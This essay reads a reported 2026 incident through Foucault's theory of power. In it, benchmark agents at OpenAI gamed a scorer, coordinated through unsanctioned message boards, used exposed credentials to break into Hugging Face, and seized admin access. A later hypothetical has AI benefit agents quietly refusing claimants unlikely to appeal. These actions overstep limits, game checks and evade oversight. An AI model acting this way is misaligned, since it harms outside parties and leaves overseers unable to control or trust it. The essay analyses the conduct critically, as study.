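The pricing experiments involved a few agents that could do little except set a price. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working alone at OpenAI found a way to write to one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as written reasoning, so investigators could look for an author of the strategy in far more detail than any historian of Mulhouse can.

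Most of what outsiders know comes from documents published on August 26. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review and left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that some of the attackers had also used.

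### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a program in one specified way and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from July 7, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Some of the tasks were, by accident, impossible to solve. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks asked for help in a shared service that agents used to install software. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

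Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without breaking into anything, and submitting those codes would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the answers, would also check how they had obtained the codes. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't include.

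The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier runs of the test, with clues about the scorer. On July 10, an agent found working login credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them for the other agents. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's own computers. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

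Other agents were still active at OpenAI. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. That day agents also gained full administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, and a security alert led staff to discover what the agents had been doing.

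### A single agent

METR had its analysis agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. All 100 joined during the hour when the most agents did. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
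| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was meant to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of them and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, but it is fairly clear that understanding the scorer was the more common motive.

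At this level, each agent had aims and stated them, often as bluntly as Foucault's phrase "the local cynicism of power" suggests. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused, including one that called the others' conduct "clearly unethical."

The agents did not understand the effort as a whole. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and only hoped to find something useful to share. They also shared a false belief about the scorer, so even an agent that had read every message would have misunderstood what the effort could achieve.

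### The message board

The agent that founded the board wanted help with one task. It didn't know that other agents had been using a different board for about five hours. When replies arrived, it apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, and didn't realise how much its own message had inspired them. Foucault wrote that strategies often have no inventor, but here the founding agent did invent one, without recognising that it had.

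The board's customs developed similarly. On July 9, one agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too crowded and set up its own mailbox, apparently unaware of the first. Others copied the idea, and one mailbox eventually held 124 entries. Agents also began using "hold" and "veto" to stop one another from spoiling shared work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically.

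Each custom dealt with a nuisance that some agent had just run into. Together, the customs formed a basic system for running the board, although no agent seems to have set out to build one.

### The group that joined

The group did have a planner. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the founder's task and a much larger budget, and the founder handed over its notes. This successor pursued three ways of fooling the scorer: replacing the program under attack with an easier one, tampering with the records of what agents had done, and tampering with the marking. It sent hundreds of assignments, which METR estimates made up about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

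Some agents even risked their own results for the others. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but might produce information for the board, and recruiters pressured reluctant agents. An agent with a very large budget left wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Like many of the volunteers, it believed it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the secret code too early, so the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to run these experiments.

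But the successor did not plan the attack on Hugging Face. The founder seems to have started the search for credentials, and a third agent found them. That agent also found a way to extract data, and another confirmed that it worked. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing on July 11, and more than 90% of the 533 agents already on the board took part in the attack. New coordinators appeared and divided the work into "lanes". The successor also handed out some assignments, but it had its own theory that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the programs in the test. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it had assigned found no connection.

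### The test and the company

The people who set up the evaluation also had a stated aim, to measure what the models could do. They switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. They provided the shared service because agents need to install software, and they allowed large budgets because the problems were hard. Each choice is easy to defend on its own, but together they produced agents with impossible tasks, plenty of time, few restraints and a place to meet.

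OpenAI found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident, 93% were among those 198. The test's design therefore did much to bring these agents together, though no designer had wanted them to gather.

OpenAI had trained the main research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. These traits also developed in ways that nobody at the company appears to have planned. During a training run that contributed to the model, complicated cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common, and the training reinforced the cheating.

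Several people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem. An internal team noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May. In late June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, the company rebuilt the shared service, which incidentally wiped the board. The leaders responsible for that response did not understand the agents' messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, but the agents had a new board two days later.

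The company was not running its monitors of written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Monitoring would have let people see more of the incident, which no person seems to have been able to do until July 19.

### How it compares with Mulhouse

Much of this resembles what happened in Mulhouse. The participants had local aims, and their tactics supported one another, because a stolen credential was more useful once agents could share it. The board served some of the functions Foucault attributed to chambers of commerce and employers' unions, because agents used it to pass on what had worked and correct what had not. The July 19 agents then found a new use for what others had left behind.

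Workers in Mulhouse did leave, and an employer who built houses could see whether they stayed. The agents were responding to a check that did not exist. They normally stopped running once they had submitted an answer, so they could not learn whether a trick had worked, though some tried to arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own run had ended. Foucault said that the employers' strategy succeeded because it met an urgent need. The agents' strategy grew without meeting any need, because enough of them believed that the same need existed and could see their peers making progress towards meeting it.

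The agents were also far more alike than the employers. About 95% of those in the attack ran on the same research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood messages that seem too cryptic for a stranger, and METR suggests this was because similar models working on similar tasks shared enough context. Two agents also came up with mailboxes independently. Some of the apparent coordination may therefore be similarity, which could produce a coherent pattern with less communication than the employers needed.

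### A collective strategist or an authorless strategy

On one reading, the agents became a collective strategist by forming a plan together, much as a company can. They shared the goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer, and they pooled what they learned. They handed on their work when a run was ending, and many obeyed a "hold" even when it delayed them. The investigators think the agents together reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

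On the other reading, many explicit local moves combined into something that none of the agents had conceived. The founder's misunderstanding supports this reading, and so does the attack's origin in a chance discovery that drew in agents from other projects. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. The agents also interfered with one another. One group complained that others had ignored its requests to pause, and one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal before going ahead. OpenAI concluded that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

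The first reading fits the research into fooling the scorer quite well. From July 9, that work had a goal, a division into approaches and a coordinator who adjusted it. People who hold that AI agents merely join an authorless network should treat this as at least partial evidence against their view. The second reading fits the start of the attack better, but by the afternoon of July 11 the attack had coordinators too, so a strategy that began without an author may have been gaining several. No one has yet found an author for the incident as a whole, including the test and the warnings the company missed.

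All eleven agents that the analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early on July 12, and activity fell sharply. But many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment, so the fall doesn't show how much the rest of the group depended on the coordinators.

Some of the evidence for a collective plan may also be overstated. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated they were. The agents constantly wrote about owners, teams and deadlines, and a reader who takes those words at face value will conclude that the agents formed an organisation.

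Some records that could help decide between the readings already exist. The investigators searched the transcripts for large joint projects and team structures, but did not have time to review much of the resulting analysis. Examining the transcripts more closely could show whether any coordinator had planned the attack before the opportunity arose, and whether agents changed course when they received an assignment or simply when they saw the news. Exact times for each action would also help, since the investigators had to reconstruct most of them.

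It would be better still to run an experiment in which researchers restart agents from the morning of July 11 without the coordinators' messages and see how many still join. But OpenAI has restricted access to the main model, and the investigators could not query it. Training records matter too, because they might show whether OpenAI had rewarded this kind of collaboration. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists that sort of question among those METR wants investigators to pursue. Much of the material should survive, since 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve it, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

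### What others made of it

Early reports gave a simpler account. The headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, described one model acting on its own. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". One of the investigators agreed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and added that it might be the last such warning.

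California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, explained the attack by how OpenAI was run. On November 16, he sued the company for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), he dismissed "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth before safety. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but it had disclosed only 27 of these cases publicly. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face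 hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

Bonta's explanation has something in common with Foucault's view of power. A culture is a pattern of many people's habits and priorities. The suit also alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, which is different from alleging that anyone planned it.

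The reactions also resemble what Foucault called strategic completion, in which people find a use for an effect that nobody wanted. In September, 25 attorneys general, including Bonta, cited the break-in when they urged Congress to regulate AI. OpenAI used the break-in to justify stricter monitoring of its own research. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join, so that people could honour it.

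Most of these people were using the story of the attack, whereas the French police recruited the delinquents themselves as informers. OpenAI came closer to that when it used the attackers' transcripts to test its monitoring tools and adjust them to catch similar behaviour. But police who relied on informers had a reason to want a steady supply of delinquents, and neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general have an obvious reason to want another attack. Criminals might, and OpenAI warns that they could start using groups of agents like this one. That would be a much closer parallel, because they would be using the unwanted effect itself.

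## Domination, resistance and blame when there is a strategist

Hugging Face could shut the agents out within days. If an AI agent turns down someone's benefit claim, that person is in a much weaker position. Whether power has a strategist matters to her in practice, because she may want to know how to fight the decision and whom to blame.

### Resistance from the inside

Immediately after the paragraph on intention in *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault states that where there is power, there is resistance, and that this resistance is never outside power. It arises at many scattered points rather than from a single place of "great Refusal" where all revolts start. Some resistance is planned and some spontaneous, some violent and some quick to compromise. Occasionally people link enough of these points together to make a revolution possible.

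One of Foucault's examples suggests that people can resist power effectively from inside it. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder, which helped extend social control over it. Homosexuals then used the same medical vocabulary to demand recognition and argue that homosexuality was natural. Similarly, a claimant can fight a refusal by quoting the office's own definition of disability.

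Foucault also thought that power relations depend on these points of resistance, which act as their "adversary, target, support, or handle". For example, an office that hears appeals finds out which of its rules people won't put up with. A strategist that prevented all opposition would lose this information.

### Open games and frozen relations

In the January 1984 interview in *Ethics*, Foucault admitted that he might not have been clear about power at first, and distinguished it from domination. In a strategic game, people try to direct one another's conduct, and their positions can change. He told his interviewer that his age might be intimidating at first, but that he might end up intimidated by someone younger. In a state of domination, power relations are frozen. He placed techniques of government between the two. These are the ways people run anything from an institution to a household,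 and people often use them to establish and maintain domination.

Foucault's example of domination was conventional marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could deceive her husband, take his money or refuse him sex, but none of this reversed the situation. Domination therefore leaves room for some resistance, though the resistance rarely changes much.

Foucault said that domination arises when an individual or a social group manages to block a field of power relations by economic, political or military means. His analysis therefore already has a term for a strategist's victory. But domination can also exist without a strategist, as in marriage, an institution that no husband designed. In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault described a more complete victory, in which one side reduces the other to total impotence and victory replaces the exercise of power.

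In *A minimum of domination*, Freyenhagen (2026) points out that Foucault wavered on whether domination is a separate category or one end of a scale. A man in chains is outside power relations, but the wife in the example can still act. Freyenhagen prefers a scale of how far people can resist and reverse roles. A student is somewhere in the middle, because she can contest a mark, file a complaint or write a teaching evaluation that affects the professor's promotion.

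### A benefits office that predicts appeals

Suppose a government office uses AI agents to decide disability claims. Officials tell the agents to cut spending and keep the number of successful appeals low. The agents can estimate from old files how likely each person is to appeal. Nobody tells them to refuse people who are unlikely to appeal, but doing so would meet both targets.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with valid claims, 100 have a 60% chance of appealing a refusal and the other 900 have a 5% chance. If the agents wrongly refuse 200 people at random, the office can expect about 21 appeals, 12 from the 20 persistent people and 9 from the other 180. If the agents choose all 200 from the less persistent group, it can expect only 10. The office makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but a minister could present the drop in appeals as a sign of better decisions.

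American health insurers have come close to parts of this. Many older Americans get their public health cover through private Medicare Advantage plans, which can require approval before they pay for treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*, UnitedHealthcare had a working group by December 2022 on using machine learning to predict which cases involving care after a hospital stay would lead to a successful appeal. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad refusals before they do harm, or to concentrate refusals on people who will accept them.

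Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’* reports that fewer than 10% of refusals led to an appeal in 2022. But two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare in July that it had reversed 99.7% of the refusals of nursing-facility admission that people had appealed. The figure, which comes from requests the company processed in June 2024, shows how much can depend on whether anyone objects. It doesn't show that nearly all the refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. One of the two senators, Blumenthal (2025), had earlier warned of a federal plan to bring AI-powered approval to traditional Medicare, the government-run version, from 2026.

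### Can a strategist prevent resistance?

Whether the imaginary office refutes Foucault depends on whether his claim is about what people can do or what they actually do. In the 1984 interview, he said that power relations necessarily include the possibility of resistance. The office doesn't refute this, because all 200 people can still appeal, even though the agents picked them for being the least persistent. In 1976, however, he had written that points of resistance are present everywhere in the network. If this is a prediction about behaviour, it could be false of the office if the agents became good enough at choosing whom to refuse.

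The agents might go further and stop telling claimants about refusals, leaving them unable to appeal. Foucault would presumably say that the power relation had then ended, at least for those decisions. This makes his claim that where there is power there is resistance true by definition, because any case in which resistance is impossible no longer counts as power. The definition is still useful, because it implies that urging these claimants to stand up for themselves is pointless until a court or an auditor has made the office inform them.

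The agents' foresight also has limits. Foucault wrote that a power relation turns into a struggle when one side can no longer steer the other's actions and has to react after the event. Prediction delays this, but the agents predict from past appeals. If they prevent nearly all appeals, they get little new evidence, and their estimates go out of date. They also estimate each person separately. If a charity starts checking every refusal letter and filing appeals on people's behalf, the 5% estimate becomes wrong for all 200 at once.

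The agents could foresee the charity too, and advise the office to restrict who may represent a claimant. But that would give the charity and its supporters a reason to fight the office openly. Foucault thought that attempts to make the insubordinate submit either leave them completely powerless or lead to a confrontation with them as adversaries.

Freyenhagen separates states of domination from "effects of domination", which occur when people accept a power relation as more fixed than it is and so help to fix it. If claimants think the computer's decision is final, they won't appeal, which makes it final. Something like this may partly explain why so few patients appeal, though illness, urgency and paperwork surely matter too. To the extent that it does, publishing the success rate of appeals would weaken the insurers' power over patients.

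### Fraser's objection

So far we have assumed that the office is doing something wrong. Fraser (1981), in *Foucault on Modern Power*, argued that Foucault wasn't entitled to make that kind of assumption. She asked, "Why is struggle preferable to submission?" Foucault claimed to describe power as one might describe a war, without asking whether it was legitimate, but a description of a war doesn't explain why anyone should take a side.

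Fraser agreed with Foucault that all social practices constrain people, just as any benefits office has to ask for some proof of disability. But she thought he used the word "power" for too many kinds of constraint, whereas social theorists after Max Weber had carefully distinguished authority, force, violence and domination. He therefore needed criteria for telling acceptable power from unacceptable power. She suspected that his descriptions of prisons and surveillance owed some of their force to the liberal ideas of rights and dignity that he claimed to have set aside. Patton (1994), in *Foucault's Subject of Power*, called the lack of criteria one of two themes that Foucault's critics constantly return to.

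In 1989, Patton replied that Foucault's concept of power is purely descriptive, and that power in this sense is not the opposite of freedom. Power helps make people who they are, so it can't be bad in itself. On this view, criticism should distinguish the necessary limits on what people can do or become from those that are accidents of history, and help existing movements change the latter. A historian could help claimants by showing how officials came to define "fit for work" as they do, but the claimants still wouldn't know which new definition would be better. Foucault's later definition of power as action upon the actions of others doesn't help them decide, because a fair appeal procedure and a rigged one both influence what claimants do.

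Freyenhagen answers more directly that Foucault stated his standard openly. In the 1984 interview, Foucault said that people should be able to play games of power "with as little domination as possible". *Power, Government, Politics* also reads the interview as a normative critique of domination. Freyenhagen thinks critics missed the standard because they were looking for a positive ideal with a philosophical foundation, whereas a view about what to avoid can also guide action. The standard permits some domination. Restraining an attacker for a time to prevent a rape would count as domination, but as the lesser evil.

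This is a good answer to Fraser's charge that Foucault had no standard, though she made the charge three years before he gave the interview. It is a less persuasive answer to her question of why anyone should resist. Freyenhagen replies that the demand for a foundation already assumes a disputed view of what philosophy is for. That reply will probably satisfy someone who hates having no say in decisions about her life, but it may not satisfy someone who only wants the office to pay the right people.

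The difference becomes clear if the agents never make a mistake. Everyone who meets the definition of disability gets the money the same day, and the office abolishes appeals because none could succeed. Fraser had a similar worry about Foucault. According to *Foucault, Normativity, and Freedom* (Mascaretti, 2019), she charged that he couldn't explain what would be objectionable about an autonomous society under total surveillance. Mascaretti replies that criticism is a way to free people from the accepted truths that sustain power over them.

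*Foucault Beyond Anarchism* (2020) suggests a more practical reply. It defines freedom as the ability to reflect critically on how one became the subject one is, and holds that this ability depends on political and social institutions. An appeals tribunal could be one of them, because it gives people somewhere to argue that the definition of disability is wrong, as well as correcting mistakes. The perfect office applies the definition without error, but people have one fewer place to dispute it.

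### When the dominating party is a machine

Foucault spoke of domination by an individual or a social group, and an AI agent is neither. But his standard needs little change to cover one, because it concerns what the dominated can do. A wife in the nineteenth century was in much the same position whether her husband, the law or custom kept her there. Likewise, we can find out how far claimants can resist AI agents without deciding what the agents are.

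Role reversal is harder to apply to AI agents. A student's assessment may affect a professor's promotion, but an AI agent has no career to lose. However, an official can quickly switch the agent off, which is a greater power than any student has over a professor. So we also need to ask who can reverse the relation. In the benefits office, only the officials can, so the claimants' best chance is to put pressure on them. If nobody could switch the agents off, the officials would be in a state of domination too.

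Foucault thought that keeping domination low requires rules of law, techniques of management, and an *ethos* (a way of conducting oneself). The first two work well enough with machines. A law could require the office to explain each refusal and offer a hearing. As a management technique, the office could recheck a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. That would expose the agents' trick by showing that the 200 people had valid claims.

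*Ethos* is harder to apply to an AI agent. Foucault took the idea from Greek philosophers, who held that a good ruler limits his power over others by exercising power over himself, while a tyrant is a slave to his appetites. Developers can train an agent not to exploit timid claimants, and they should. But for Foucault, people develop this kind of restraint by working on themselves, so the training fits better under techniques of management.

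Controlling the agents tightly wouldn't itself count as domination unless the agents were free subjects, which is doubtful.

### "Nobody planned it" and "the AI planned it"

Describing power as having no author can give everyone an excuse. In April 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee discussed software that points doctors and nurses to evidence in a patient's file, according to minutes the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained for an October 2024 staff report. Members asked whether the software might introduce bias and were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for checking the evidence. They were also told that it saved six to ten minutes per case.

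At the same meeting, the committee learned that tests of another model, for automatic approvals, had led to more refusals. According to the minutes, this was because reviewers had previously missed evidence against approval. The committee approved the first tool that day and tentatively approved the second a month later. The company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022.

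The minutes don't prove that these tools caused the rise, and Fierce Healthcare quotes a statement saying that the staff report mischaracterises the facts. But if the tools did contribute, the committee could say that clinicians made the decisions, the clinicians could say that they followed the evidence they were shown, and the developers could say that they only saved people time. Anyone who calls the result an anonymous strategy seems to accept all these excuses. Fraser noted that someone analysing a strategy can normally say who is dominating whom, which Foucault declined to do.

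The best reply is that a strategy without an author still consists of tactics that have authors. The minutes show what the committee knew when it voted. From then on, its members could foresee more refusals and had a duty to find out whether those refusals were justified. When Foucault wrote that the field "has nothing to do with guilt or innocence", he was rejecting the idea of putting reason itself on trial, not excusing officials.

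This reply works best when people write things down. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the staff report warned that insurers had probably not documented some of the worst practices, because they relied on informal pressure on employees. In such cases, investigators need witnesses. Even with a full record, the blame that each person deserves may not account for the whole harm. It seems better to admit this than to invent a mastermind to blame for the rest.

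Naming the AI as the strategist creates a different excuse. In the imaginary office, the officials never ordered the agents to refuse timid people. The agents worked that out themselves, so "the AI did it" would accurately describe where the plan came from. The more inventive the agents are, the more sincerely their makers and users can say they were surprised. But the agents can't pay compensation or feel ashamed.

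But a strategist isn't necessarily a subject who can answer for what it does, so finding that an agent made a plan doesn't shift the blame to the agent. If anything, people who use a strategist should take more care. The officials gave the agents a target because the agents would find their own ways to reach it, so the officials had good reason to check what those ways were. They could have asked why appeals had halved when the number of refusals hadn't changed.

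Sometimes a maker will take every reasonable precaution and still not foresee what an agent does. There may then be nobody to blame, but the law can still determine who pays for the harm. In many legal systems, for example, keepers of dangerous animals may have to pay for an injury even if they were not careless.

Instead of using either excuse, a company can say that a human reviewer made the decision. Insurers told the subcommittee that only humans could make final refusals. But the subcommittee found that employees may have been under pressure to follow the software's recommendations. A nurse who risks trouble whenever she disagrees with the software is poorly placed to take responsibility for its mistakes. Investigators could find out how much of the decision was hers by checking how often reviewers overrule the software and what happens to those who do.
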